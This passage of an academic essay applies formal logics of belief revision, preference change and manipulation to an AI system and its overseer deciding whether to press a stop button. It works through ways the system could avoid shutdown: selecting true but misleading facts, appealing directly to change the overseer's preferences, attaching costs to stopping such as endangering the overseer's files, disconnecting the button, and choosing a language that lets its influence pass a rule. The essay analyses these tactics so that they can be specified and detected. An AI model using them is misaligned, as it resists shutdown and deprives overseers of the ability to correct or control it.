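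The sources of a preference change are not always easy to tell apart. Lang and van der Torre borrow an example from Liu about Alice, who is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery. If the model counts Alice's wealth as part of the world, her ranking can put cheap flats first in worlds where she is poor and good flats first in worlds where she is rich, so the win changes the world but not her ranking. If the model leaves her wealth out, her tastes have changed.

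### Revising beliefs under a fixed ranking

The formal part of Lang and van der Torre's paper covers only the learning of facts, which in their model changes the plausibility order but never the preference order. The two orders have to be separate because, as van Eijck observes in *Yet More Modal Logics of Preference Change and Belief Revision* (2008), if people believed whatever is true in the worlds they most prefer, nobody could believe that they were in a bad situation, so H could not believe that A is faulty.

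A revision function specifies how news changes the plausibility order. Lang and van der Torre ask which conditions this function must meet for preferences to behave sensibly, without choosing a particular function. A common choice is the radical upgrade ⇑φ, applied to the plausibility order instead of the preference order. In *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, van Benthem and Liu use it for "soft information", which people accept but may have to give up later.

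Suppose H, who believes that A is faulty, learns that it is sound:

1. Before the news, the most plausible stopped world is stopped-faulty and the most plausible running world is running-faulty. H ranks stopped-faulty higher and therefore prefers stopping.
2. The revision by ¬f moves both sound worlds above both faulty worlds in the plausibility order. Within each pair, the two worlds remain equally plausible.
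3. H now compares stopped-sound with running-sound, ranks running-sound higher and therefore prefers running.

All three liftings give this result. No world has moved in the preference order, so H would still choose a stopped system over a faulty running one, whereas after the radical upgrade ⇑¬s of that order, H would not. Lang and van der Torre note that decision theory treats their diner similarly. The expected utility of eating changes because the probabilities change, while the utilities of the outcomes stay the same.

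### When news should make no difference

Lang and van der Torre state eight postulates about when a preference should survive news. Write Pφ for "H prefers φ to not-φ", Bφ for "H believes φ" and [∗φ] for "after H learns φ". One postulate is that people who learn that they have what they want go on wanting it:

Pφ → [∗φ]Pφ

This holds for every lifting if the revision keeps the old order within the φ-worlds and within the not-φ-worlds, as the radical upgrade does. The most plausible φ-worlds and the most plausible not-φ-worlds are then the same before and after the news, and the preference depends only on them. For the same reason, Pφ also still holds after the news that φ is false. An overseer who wants A stopped will still want it stopped after learning that it is still running. The postulate fails on Boutilier's method, because after the news the most plausible worlds overall may all be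 φ-worlds or all be not-φ-worlds.

It can also fail if the revision is too crude. Lang and van der Torre describe a "drastic" revision that keeps the order among the φ-worlds but makes all the not-φ-worlds equally implausible. Their counterexample is abstract, but the stop button gives a similar one. H believes that A is faulty, wants to stop it, and then learns that it has stopped. After a drastic revision, running-faulty and running-sound are equally plausible, so H no longer believes that A would be faulty if it were running, which was the reason for stopping it. An optimistic H compares the better of the two, running-sound, with stopped-faulty, and wants A running again.

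Another postulate is that people's preferences should not change when they hear what they already believe:

Bφ ∧ Pψ → [∗φ]Pψ

Lang and van der Torre prove this for the method used here, which compares the most plausible worlds on each side, provided that news someone already believes leaves the whole plausibility order unchanged. The radical upgrade does not meet this condition, and their counterexample can be adapted to the stop button. Suppose H believes that A has stopped and is sound, but thinks A would have to be faulty if it were still running, since a sound system would have obeyed the stop command. From most to least plausible, the worlds are stopped-sound, stopped-faulty, running-faulty and running-sound. H compares stopped-sound with running-faulty and prefers stopping. H then hears that A is sound, and the order becomes stopped-sound, running-sound, stopped-faulty, running-faulty.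 H now compares stopped-sound with running-sound and prefers running. H already believed that A was sound, but the news changed what H thinks A would be like if it were running.

This cannot happen if H regards neither stopping nor running as exceptional. The most plausible worlds then include both stopping and running worlds, and the radical upgrade leaves them in place when H already believes the news. Lang and van der Torre consider this restriction natural when the person controls the matter, as H does with the button. In the ordinary stop-button situation, a belief-driven change therefore requires H to learn something H did not already believe, and anyone investigating the change can look for that new information.

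However, news can change H's preference without contradicting anything H believes. If H is undecided about whether A is sound, a pessimistic H will switch from stopping to running on learning that A is sound, and an optimistic H will switch from running to stopping on learning that A is faulty. Only the strong lifting guarantees that a preference survives news compatible with H's beliefs, and an undecided H has no preference under that lifting.

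Lang and van der Torre give sufficient conditions for their postulates but do not prove that a given list of postulates holds exactly when the revision and the lifting have certain properties. They call such results a long-term goal.

### The true report

When an engineer repairs A and A tells H so, H's earlier belief was correct, but the world has since changed. Lang and van der Torre follow the usual terminology of belief change, in which "revision" means learning facts about an unchanged world and "update" means adjusting to a changed one. They say the two affect preferences in much the same way, and H ends up preferring running after either, but H may draw different conclusions about other things.

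Suppose an alarm has gone off, and H believes both that A is faulty and that the alarm works. If H revises by "A is sound", the most plausible explanation left may be that the alarm is broken, and H may well ignore it next time. If H instead updates on the repair, H changes only the belief about the fault, keeps the belief that the alarm works, and concludes that A is now sound. A therefore ought to mention the engineer's repair, even though "I am sound" would also be true and would also keep A running.

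With that detail included, the true report leaves H with true beliefs and an unchanged preference order, and H wants the system to run because it is sound. H no longer wants to stop A, which is how an attentive overseer should respond. A specification that counted this as a loss of control would give A a reason not to report repairs, or would require H to keep wanting to stop a system that works.

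The model assumes that H believes the report. Lang and van der Torre's "acceptance" condition requires that after someone learns φ, all the most plausible worlds are φ-worlds. This is an idealisation, like assuming that a suggestion always succeeds, and a cautious overseer would ask the engineer before accepting A's word.

### True facts that mislead

The misleading selection needs a richer language, because in the original one the only fact about A's condition is whether it is faulty, and a truthful A could only confirm the fault. Add an atom t for "A passed its latest test", which makes no difference to how good a world is for H. A is faulty but has passed the test, because the test does not cover the faulty part. H does not know the result and has the following plausibility order, with stopping and running equally plausible at each level:

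| Level of plausibility | Condition of A | Latest test |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | faulty | failed |
| Second | sound | passed |
| Third (the actual situation) | faulty | passed |
| Lowest | sound | failed |

H believes that A is faulty and wants to stop it. A then reports, truthfully, that it passed the test. In the most plausible worlds where A passed, it is sound, so H concludes that A is sound and now prefers to let it run. H has reasoned sensibly from a true statement to a false belief, and H's preference order has not changed.

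Van Benthem and Liu use conditional beliefs to predict such effects. H believes ψ on condition φ if ψ is true in all the most plausible φ-worlds. For plain facts, H will then also believe ψ after learning φ. H believes "sound" on condition "passed" before A has said anything. A system that knows H's conditional beliefs can therefore search the facts for one that will keep it running if H learns it. An auditor with the same knowledge can search for the facts that would mislead H and make sure H hears the rest.

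H's original belief that A is faulty was true, but it was not what van Benthem and Liu call a safe belief, one that no true news can overturn. A belief in a plain fact is safe if the fact is true in every world that H has not ruled out and that is at least as plausible as the actual one. In the table, "sound and passed" is more plausible than the actual situation, so H's belief was not safe. Overseers cannot in general check whether a belief is safe, because that depends on which world is actual. Every world is at least as plausible as itself, so a safe belief has to be true, and H can know that a belief is safe only if H already knows that it is true.

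False beliefs are therefore never safe, and H would give up the new belief that A is sound on learning all the facts. If an engineer explains that A is still faulty and that the test does not cover the faulty part, the most plausible worlds are again faulty ones, and H wants to stop A as before. The same explanation would not change H's preference after the radical upgrade ⇑¬s, because H then knows about the fault and prefers that A run anyway. After the true report, H would still want A to run on learning further facts, because A really is sound. Giving H all the relevant facts distinguishes these three cases, provided that H believes them and somebody other than A can supply them.

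The misleading selection and the true report are both belief-driven, so a rule that protects only the preference order permits both. A rule that A may say only true things also permits both. To exclude the misleading selection, a specification has to refer to the beliefs H ends up with, for example by requiring that A never cause H to believe it is sound when it is faulty. This requirement is broader than a ban on deception, since an honest engineer who did not know about the gap in the test could mislead H with the same sentence.

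### Leaving the fault out of the language

Lang and van der Torre raise a difficulty for their own approach. They note that whether the diner's ranking changes may depend on how fine-grained the language is.

Similarly, if we drop f from the stop-button language, only "running" and "stopped" remain. H ranks "stopped" higher before the true report and "running" higher afterwards, which is the effect of ⇑¬s. In this smaller language, the honest report, the misleading selection and a fully successful appeal all look like the same direct change of preference. A rule that allows A to change H's beliefs but not H's preference order would then forbid A to tell H that an engineer has made a repair.

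Adding atoms has the opposite effect. The following construction, which is not in Lang and van der Torre's paper, turns any direct change into a belief-driven one. Take two copies of the four worlds and an atom c that is false in the first copy and true in the second. Let H rank the worlds in the first copy as H did before the appeal, and those in the second as H does after it. At first H finds every world in the first copy more plausible than any in the second. H's preferences depend on the most plausible stopped and running worlds, so they follow the old ranking. We then describe the appeal as news that c is true. H's preferences now follow the new ranking, though H's ranking of the eight worlds has not changed. If c means something like "a fault of this kind does not matter", this description may even sound natural.

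The table shows how three of the changes look in each language.

| Atoms | True report | Misleading selection | Appeal accepted as ⇑¬s |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | order changes | order changes | order changes |
| s, f | only beliefs change | only beliefs change | order changes |
| s, f, c | only beliefs change | only beliefs change | only beliefs change |

A rule that permits belief-driven changes and forbids direct ones therefore forbids all three in the coarsest language and none in the finest. The rule has no definite content until someone fixes the language, and if A has a say in that, A can choose a language in which the rule permits its own influence. Van Benthem and Liu also note that one can sometimes model the same episode as a change of preference or as a change of information, and they leave the exact relationship between such descriptions for another occasion. In Van Benthem's house-buyer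 example, if the announcement about the freeway deletes the worlds without one, the four-world model shrinks to the same two-world model that a suggestion would have produced, so one cannot tell from the final model whether there was an announcement or a suggestion.

The distinction may still have content, because adding c commits the modeller to the testable claim that H, before the appeal, already preferred running to stopping on the supposition that c is true. If c means "this fault does not matter", H will probably agree, because c comes close to stating the preference itself. Habituation is a more revealing case. An atom for "H has worked with A for six months" would also make the change belief-driven, and anyone can check whether it is true. But if we ask H on the first day, H may well answer that a faulty A ought to stop after six months too. If H later disagrees with that answer,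 the ranking has changed even in the finer language.

This suggests that a workable rule needs a fixed vocabulary of facts that people can check without asking what H wants, chosen in advance, and a record of how H ranked the resulting worlds before A had much influence. A full record soon becomes impractical to collect, because each atom added to the vocabulary doubles the number of worlds, and ten atoms already give 1,024. This approach also leaves the moral argument unclassified, because people disagree about whether the conclusion of such an argument is a fact.

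### Possibilities nobody had thought of

A fixed vocabulary also assumes that someone can list the relevant possibilities beforehand. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015) object to this assumption in earlier logics. Those logics reorder a fixed set of outcomes, so the modeller has to know every possibility even if the person in the model does not.

Cadilhac and colleagues' own model uses CP-nets, or conditional preference networks, which list preferences together with the circumstances they depend on. A CP-net for H could contain "sound rather than faulty", "if faulty, stopped rather than running" and "if sound, running rather than stopped". This reproduces H's ranking, except that a stopped sound system ranks above a stopped faulty one. The model allows the list to be incomplete and its vocabulary to grow.

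In Cadilhac and colleagues' main example, someone who prefers fish to soup tastes a delicious soup and discovers that it contains turmeric, which she had never heard of. She now prefers soup to fish if the soup contains turmeric. Their rule for revising a CP-net changes as little as possible, so she still prefers fish to soup without turmeric, and she still prefers coffee to tea. They grant that this could be called a change of belief, but the usual models of belief do not cover it, because her language has changed.

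Something similar could happen to an overseer. Suppose H wants to stop a faulty A, and A points out that it could run in isolation from every other system, which H had never considered. H now prefers isolating A to stopping it, but would still stop it if isolation were impossible. H seems to have reversed a preference when we describe the change in the old language, but has refined it when we use the new one. We cannot settle which description is right by checking how H ranked isolation beforehand, because H had no view about it and asking would have introduced the idea. A rule that compares H's rankings before and after therefore cannot be applied here. Yet A may gain as much influence by choosing which new possibilities to mention as by choosing which facts to report.

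Cadilhac and colleagues also separate preference from belief differently. They call a preference "extrinsic" if it depends on beliefs about what leads to what, and "intrinsic" if it does not. Someone who wants to go shopping prefers to take the car, then learns that all the car parks are full. Under their rule, she normally replaces "car rather than bus" with "bus rather than car" if taking the bus makes it more likely that she will get to the shops and shopping by bus now has the higher expected utility. This changes the stored preference itself, whereas Lang and van der Torre would keep the ranking of worlds and change only the lifted preference. A rule against altering the overseer's CP-net would therefore forbid an AI from telling an overseer in her position that the car parks are full, even when this is true.

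Their condition on expected utility multiplies the utility of shopping by car by the probability that she goes shopping and takes the car. That probability also falls if she only comes to expect that she will not take the car, even when there is plenty of parking. Applied to an overseer, the condition would repeat the problem with Boutilier's method, under which resignation can look like a change in what H wants. Using the probability of success given that she takes the car would avoid this problem.

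The rule applies only "normally", because the shopper may decide that she still prefers the car. Cadilhac and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which people disregard outcomes they believe they cannot achieve and act on the best of the rest. So A can also keep H from pressing the button by convincing H that it is disconnected. H's CP-net would still rank stopping above running, and H would say so if asked.

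Some preferences change without any new belief or possibility. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a smoker who gives up cigarettes to be healthy and to stop her friends' nagging. At first she still craves them, but after some months she dislikes smoking. Habituation is similar in that H minds the fault at first and later does not. Their model can record the new preference and keep the others consistent with it, but it does not explain where the preference came from, which they say is not their aim. *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* also leaves aside the source of new preferences. An investigator needs to know that source to determine whether A caused the change.

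The source of a preference change also matters to people who can foresee that their preferences may change. Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two examples from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In one, a man wants to book a holiday but knows that by the next morning he may no longer think it worth the price. In the other, he wants to buy nothing at a market but knows that the hawkers may talk him into buying something if he listens. The chance that he changes his mind is one half in both examples, and the decision trees are identical, yet it seems wise to wait before booking the holiday and to ignore the hawkers. Cadilhac and colleagues distinguish the examples by adding a preference for acting on reason rather than impulse, and they make the preferences for waiting and for not listening depend on it.

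An overseer who has decided to stop a faulty system faces the same choice about whether to hear it out. If H expects A to behave like a hawker, H should press the button before listening. But an overseer who never listens will miss a true report that an engineer has fixed the fault.

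## Persuasion, pressure and manipulation in logics of action

Whether H should hear A out depends partly on what A is trying to achieve, which neither the preference order nor the plausibility order represents. The upgrade ♯¬s is the same operation whether A set out to win H over or H read too much into a casual remark. Logics of action can express the difference because their formulas describe what agents bring about and, in some versions, whether they do so on purpose.

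### Deliberate effects and side effects

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, first define manipulation in words. A manipulator deliberately uses another agent as an instrument while making sure to conceal this from the victim. The longer journal version, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), keeps this definition. For an agent A, their logic has four operators:

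- K_A φ: A knows φ.
- B_A φ: A believes φ.
- E_A φ: A's actions lead to φ, whether or not A meant them to.
- D_A φ: φ is a deliberate effect of what A does. (Leturc and Bonnet write this as E with a superscript d.)

The last two have to be separate because of side effects. Suppose someone crashes a car on purpose to claim the insurance, and a person on the road dies. An earlier definition by Lorini and Sartor counts an effect as deliberate if the agent sees to it and it was not bound to happen anyway. The death meets both conditions, but Leturc and Bonnet object that the driver deliberately crashed the car without deliberately killing anyone.

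In their models, E_A φ is true if φ is true in every world that a relation for A's actions connects to the current one. Anything that follows from φ is also true in those worlds, so E_A covers every consequence of φ. For D_A, each world instead has a list of sets of worlds, and D_A φ is true at a world if the set of φ-worlds is on that world's list. The list can include the set of worlds with a crash but not the set of worlds with a death, even if every world with a crash also has a death, so D_A need not cover every consequence of φ.

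The list has to obey some rules:

- D_A φ → E_A φ. Deliberate effects are effects, and since E_A φ → φ, they really occur.
- ¬D_A ⊤. Nobody deliberately brings about a tautology.
- D_A φ ∧ D_A ψ → D_A(φ ∧ ψ). Two deliberate effects make a joint one.
- D_A φ → K_A D_A φ, and ¬D_A φ → K_A ¬D_A φ. Agents know what they are doing deliberately and what they are not.

The third rule does not work in reverse. Leturc and Bonnet give the example of someone who deliberately eats a cake with hazelnuts but does not deliberately eat the hazelnuts by themselves. The reverse rule would also add to the list every set that contains a listed set. The set of all worlds contains every other set, so anyone who did anything deliberately would also deliberately bring about a tautology.

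The habituation case shows why this matters to an overseer. If H stops minding the fault because A is pleasant and useful to work with, E_A is true of H's change in attitude, but D_A need not be.

### Formulas for hidden and open influence

The table gives Leturc and Bonnet's main definitions, with A as the influencer and H as the person influenced.

| Kind of influence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Manipulation into doing φ | D_A(E_H φ ∧ ¬K_H D_A E_H φ ∧ ψ) |
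| Manipulation into doing φ deliberately | D_A(D_H φ ∧ ¬K_H D_A D_H φ ∧ ψ) |
| Manipulation into not doing φ | D_A(¬E_H φ ∧ ¬K_H D_A ¬E_H φ ∧ ψ) |
| Coercion | D_A(D_H φ ∧ K_H D_A D_H φ ∧ ψ) |
| Persuasion | D_A(B_H φ ∧ ψ) |
| Deception by hiding the source | D_A(B_H φ ∧ ¬K_H D_A B_H φ ∧ ψ) |
| Deception by a credible lie | B_A ¬φ ∧ D_A(B_H φ ∧ ¬K_H B_A ¬φ ∧ ψ) |

In each row, ψ stands for the rest of A's plan, and the formula has to be true for at least one ψ. We need ψ because a plan can be deliberate as a whole without each of its parts being deliberate. Leturc and Bonnet take ψ from a finite set of formulas that the agents can reason about. They point out that failing to find a manipulation therefore proves little, unless the agents consider only formulas in that set.

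The first row covers, for example, an advertiser who uses subliminal images to sell a product. The advertiser deliberately gets the buyer to do something and makes sure that the buyer does not know this. Without the concealment, Leturc and Bonnet call it only influence. Each form of manipulation also has a variant with B_H in place of K_H, which requires that H not even believe that A is at work. An overseer who rightly suspects A but has no proof can be manipulated in the K_H sense but not in the B_H sense.

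The third row applies to the stop button when φ is s. Leturc and Bonnet illustrate this row with an attack that cuts a computer off from its network without the computer detecting this. Secretly cutting the wire behind the stop button has the same form, and so does a conversation after which H no longer wants to press the button, provided that A hides the conversation's purpose. In both cases ¬E_H s is true, and the formula cannot distinguish an overseer who is unable to stop the system from one who doesn't want to.

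The coercion formula has a different problem. It seems to describe open influence in general. Leturc and Bonnet's example of coercion is a robber with a gun, who makes sure that the victim knows about the pressure, but the formula mentions neither a threat nor a penalty. In their worked example, a seller praises a product and tells a customer that they are free to check the information themselves. In one scenario, the seller manipulates the customer by building trust in order to make the sale, and the customer cannot tell whether the seller had this aim. In another, the customer buys without trusting the seller and knows that the seller intended the sale. Leturc and Bonnet show that this second scenario satisfies the coercion formula, although the seller has threatened nothing. A successful request also satisfies it, as when a colleague says "Please stop it" and H stops, knowing that the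 colleague intended this.

The first three formulas are also weaker than the definition in words. Since D_A(φ ∧ χ) does not imply D_A φ, the first formula can be true even when A did not deliberately make H do anything. H then has no deliberate effect to know about, so the concealment clause is trivially true. Leturc and Bonnet also list instrumentalisation and concealment as separate formulas, D_A E_H φ and D_A ¬K_H D_A E_H φ, and requiring both avoids the problem.

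Leturc and Bonnet prove that if A deliberately brings H to bring about φ, then A's own actions lead to φ. They conclude that a manipulator bears some responsibility for what the victim does. In the stop button case, this means that a system that talks its overseer H into leaving it running is a cause of its continued running, even though H made the decision.

### Changing beliefs or removing options

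These formulas do not specify how A gets H to act. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes persuasion, which changes what people believe, from "regimentation", which adds or removes options.

In their example, John has back pain and visits a website, where a bot recommends a drug. The bot promises that the drug will remove all pain and cause no dependency, although it knows the drug is addictive. John buys the drug and starts taking it. His wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so John stops.

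In the model, each world comes with a complete future course of events, called a history, and each history is good, neutral or bad for each agent. Agents also regard some histories as plausible and others as not. An optimistic agent picks the option with the best plausible outcome, and a pessimistic agent the one whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, much as the optimistic and pessimistic liftings compare propositions. Persuasion and influence then have similar definitions:

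- A persuades H of φ if A knows that A's own choice guarantees that H will believe φ at the next step, and that this was not inevitable.
- A influences H to bring about φ if A knows that A's own choice guarantees that H, if rational, will bring about φ at the next step, and that this was not inevitable.

Bonnet and colleagues prove that persuasion can produce influence. If A persuades an optimistic H that one available option would be good and the others would not, and A knows that H is optimistic and free to choose it, then A influences H to choose it. The bot succeeds this way because a good future for John is one without pain or addiction, and he now believes that only the drug leads there. Ann succeeds because, once the pills are gone, doing nothing is John's only option and so trivially the rational one.

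An AI system that disconnected the stop button would be doing what Ann does, so a specification that deals only with ability covers regimentation but not persuasion.

Bonnet and colleagues define deception as persuading someone of φ while believing that φ will be false. Deception is malevolent if the deceiver also thinks that holding the belief is bad for the victim, as the bot does, benevolent if the deceiver thinks it is good for them, and reckless if the deceiver knows neither. None of this depends on what the deceiver says, so the definition also fits the misleading selection, where A states only truths. An honest engineer who does not know about the gap in the test is not deceiving anyone, because the engineer believes the conclusion too.

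Definitions of lying start from the statement instead. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) uses separate operators for belief, intention and communication. A liar communicates something they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true, and intends the hearer to believe it. In the misleading selection, A believes everything it says, so it is not lying. The paper treats withheld information and half-truths as separate categories, and it leaves the hearer's change of belief out of the model. One can therefore check a rule against lying by examining A alone, while a rule against deception also requires a model of H.

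Neither the bot nor Ann changes what John wants. Bonnet and colleagues state explicitly that joint actions do not modify the agents' utilities over histories, and one of their reduction axioms makes this precise:

δgood_H ↔ (occ(δ) → good_H)

Here δ is a combination of actions by all the agents, and occ(δ) means that δ is about to occur. Under the axiom, if δ occurs, the current history is good for H afterwards exactly when it was good for H before. If a second bot got John to stop minding addiction, a modeller could mark the futures in which he has grown used to his addiction as good for him. But the axiom would make those futures good for him from the start, when he would have rejected them.

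### Manipulation over the course of a dialogue

A long conversation may influence someone in small steps. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) tracks these steps with a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has a strength between 0 and 1 for each participant, who goes from disbelieving the argument to believing it when its strength crosses a threshold. A dialogue counts as successful manipulation if it contains belief change, concealment and intent.

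Brännström and colleagues use a real exchange between a chatbot and a man who received a nine-year sentence for trying to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He told the chatbot that he thought this was his purpose, and the chatbot called that wise. He asked why, and it replied that he was very well trained. In the model, the strength of the man's opening statement starts at 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3. It rises to 0.8 once the chatbot's approval takes effect, falls to 0.4 when he asks why, and returns to 0.8 after the chatbot's answer. The paper treats beliefs as unobservable, so these figures depend on its assumptions about both participants, including that the man did not at first believe his own opening statement.

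They represent intent as a belief about a later belief. The speaker intends the hearer to believe p if the speaker believes at one step that the hearer will believe p at the next. A speaker conceals an argument relative to a claim if a chain of links connects the two and the hearer accepts every link, but sees no direct link between the argument and the claim.

An honest engineer could satisfy all these conditions. Suppose the engineer tells H that the system is safe, H asks why, and the engineer truthfully replies that she has replaced the faulty part. The reply answers H's question, which challenged the claim, so a chain connects the reply to the claim. If H sees no direct link between them, the engineer has "concealed" the reply. The engineer also expects H to believe the claim, and H comes to believe it. Sakama and colleagues' separate operator for intention would not solve this, because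 the engineer does intend to convince H. The problem is that the definition of concealment does not distinguish an indirect argument from a hidden aim.

### A definition for changes in the preference order

None of these three accounts can single out the case in which A changes H's preference order. In Leturc and Bonnet's logic, such a change appears only through what H does or fails to do. Bonnet and colleagues hold utilities fixed, and Brännström and colleagues model beliefs. One can define this case by combining Leturc and Bonnet's operators with the suggestion ♯¬s, which deletes every preference for a stopped world over a running one. This construction is new and has no completeness proof.

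Let r be "H ranks a stopped faulty system above a running faulty one". Van Benthem and Liu's language can express r, since it compares fully described situations. Let a be an atom for "H accepts the suggestion ♯¬s". Then define:

flip = a ∧ r ∧ ⟨♯¬s⟩¬r

In words, H has the preference and is accepting an upgrade that removes it. Other upgrades, such as ⇑¬s, would each add an alternative of the same form. Three kinds of influence on the preference order are then:

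- Hidden direct change: D_A flip ∧ D_A ¬K_H D_A flip.
- Open direct change: D_A flip ∧ K_H D_A flip.
- Direct change as a side effect: E_A flip ∧ ¬D_A flip.

(A fourth possibility is that A changes H's preference deliberately and H fails to notice, but A did nothing to prevent H from noticing.)

The bare appeal is an open direct change if H recognizes A's aim. Habituation is a side effect unless A aimed at it. For the true report and the misleading selection, flip is false because H's ranking of fully described situations does not change. The construction also has a weakness that comes from the distinction between belief and preference, since whether r changes depends on which facts the language can describe.

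Directly changing H's preference does not determine what H does. H may press the button out of duty even without the preference, or keep the preference and leave the system running for another reason.

### A cost attached to stopping

In the cost case, that something else is a week of H's work. Suppose A stores H's files in a form that will be lost if A stops. Before A did this, H could stop the faulty system and keep the work. The table shows how H's options have changed.

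| H's choice | Outcome before | Outcome now |
|---|---|---|
| Press | faulty system stopped, work safe | faulty system stopped, work lost |
| Wait | faulty system running, work safe | faulty system running, work safe |

Suppose H has always ranked these three outcomes as follows:

stopped, work lost ≺ running, work safe ≺ stopped, work safe

H's preference order has not changed and r is still true, but A has made the outcome H liked best unavailable, so H waits. This is pressure, meaning influence that changes a choice by attaching a penalty or a reward to it. Pressure need not change the preference order or the truth of H's beliefs. A reward for waiting would work the same way, by improving the outcome in the bottom row.

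H's lifted preference between "stopped" and "running" changes because H now believes that stopping would destroy the work. By that measure the change is belief-driven, and a truthful A could pass it off as information. It differs from an engineer's report because A made the fact true in order to influence H. Bonnet and colleagues' language can express this difference. They write □φ for "φ is true in every history still open at this moment". With l for "the work is lost", the fact that stopping would destroy the work is □(press → l), where press and l both refer to the next step. A brings about only H's belief in this formula when it merely warns H, but brings about the formula itself when it has set up the threat.

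The cost case lies between persuasion and regimentation. A leaves H able to press, but not without loss, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ stopped remains true while ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(stopped ∧ ¬l) becomes false. We can therefore detect this kind of pressure with a specification of ability that does not mention preferences, as long as it includes the right losses.

It is hard to list which burdens on stopping a system A count as pressure, because stopping any useful system imposes a burden simply by ending its services. One possible baseline comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's notion of "sludge", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains as deliberately making an action more difficult than necessary to discourage it. A specification could compare the burden of stopping A with the smallest burden that would still let A do its job equally well. Losing files that A could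 have saved elsewhere would then count against A, but losing its services would not.

Whether pressure amounts to coercion depends on how strong it is. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes coercion as offering "irresistible incentives" and as overt, whereas manipulation is covert. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) distinguishes coercion from persuasion with incentives by whether the person still has an acceptable alternative. A week's work is probably resistible for an overseer who thinks the fault is dangerous, but the loss of a job may not be. H's ranking alone does not show this difference, because stopping comes below waiting in both cases. The ranking would also need a threshold below which outcomes are unacceptable to H.

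### When pressure changes what H wants

Suppose A imposes a penalty of this kind every time H reaches for the button. At first H resents the penalty and would stop the system at once if the work were safe. A year later, H no longer minds the fault.

The proposition r can be used to test whether pressure has become direct preference change, provided that r compares a stopped faulty system with a running one and the work is safe in both cases. As long as r is true, A has only put pressure on H. If r becomes false without H gaining any relevant new belief, the repeated pressure has changed H's preference directly. The same change happens to the smoker in Cadilhac and colleagues' example, whose friends nag her. No particular number of repetitions is required. A ranking without degrees gives no warning of the change, because H's dislike of the fault may weaken for months before the order changes.

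An investigator could remove the cost and see whether H again wants to stop the system. If H still does not, H may expect the cost to return, may have come to believe the fault is harmless, or may have got into the habit of waiting. The investigator would therefore have to ask H about the cost and the fault, and have H rank described situations as well as make actual choices.

If H lost the wish to stop because H was misled, giving H all the relevant facts restores it. If H was pressured, removing the pressure restores it. Neither measure works if H's preference order has changed.

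### Must manipulation be hidden?

Leturc and Bonnet took the concealment condition from social scientists who think manipulation must be invisible to its target. Philosophers disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. In its opening example, Irving fails to persuade Tonya with reasons to do X instead of Y. He might then exaggerate the advantages of X, make her doubt her own judgment, nag her, or threaten to sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y.

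The formal distinctions divide this list quite neatly. Exaggeration changes Tonya's beliefs. The threat to sulk, or emotional blackmail, has the structure of the cost case, since Irving attaches his displeasure to Y and her ranking of outcomes can stay the same. Charming Tonya into wanting to please him looks more like a change in what she wants. People call all of these manipulation, so a logic that handles only beliefs covers only part of the ordinary notion.

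Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) give the best-known argument, in *Online Manipulation*, that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and colleagues add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. This account fits the misleading selection, where A's influence depends on H not seeing how A chose the facts. It also explains why accounts based on bypassing reason are too narrow, because A succeeds there only if H reasons correctly from what A says.

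The encyclopedia's main objection is that people commonly regard nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. One reply, which it attributes to Radim Belohrad, is that only the intent behind the influence has to be hidden. Leturc and Bonnet's formula already has this form, because ¬K_H D_A E_H φ concerns H's knowledge of what A is deliberately bringing about, which H may lack even after noticing every word A says.

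The reply doesn't help with nagging whose aim is obvious. An AI system could openly remind its overseer, twenty times a day, how much everyone will suffer if it stops. A rule against hidden influence would permit this, and would also permit other tactics once the system announced their purpose. The announcement would give the overseer a chance to resist. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* similarly notes that once people become aware of a covert influence, they take it into account when deciding. But the nagging may still work. For oversight, it seems better to treat concealment as something that makes manipulation worse than as a requirement for it, and to apply separate rules to pressure and to direct preference change.

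Another tradition comes closer to the missing case. On the trickery account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, a manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. Because it includes desire, the account would cover an A that tries to make H want something A considers wrong for H to want. This account creates a problem for oversight, however, because a system that sincerely regards its own continued running as desirable would not be manipulating H by making H want it too. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the trickery account but grants that it avoids the counterexamples to the hidden influence account.

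Susser and colleagues hold that the deeper harm of online manipulation is its challenge to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so any claim that manipulation reduced autonomy needs its own empirical evidence. If this is correct, a test showing that H still reflects and decides independently would not rule out manipulation by A.

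### Must it be deliberate?

Deliberateness is the harder condition to apply to an AI system. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also includes it, defining manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. In Leturc and Bonnet's logic, the modeller supplies the list of deliberate effects. Nobody writes such a list for a system that learned its behaviour in training, and the rules for D_A would require the system to know whether it is bringing about each effect deliberately. Bonnet and colleagues say they use mental terms for artificial agents only as convenient shortcuts, which leaves open what the terms stand for.

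An investigator might get some evidence from behaviour by comparing how A treats people who can press its stop button with how it treats people who cannot. If A praises only those who can, and tries to make them feel guilty when praise stops working, the purpose of this behaviour is probably to influence whether they press the button. The comparison would not show that A knows what it is doing, which the introspection rules require.

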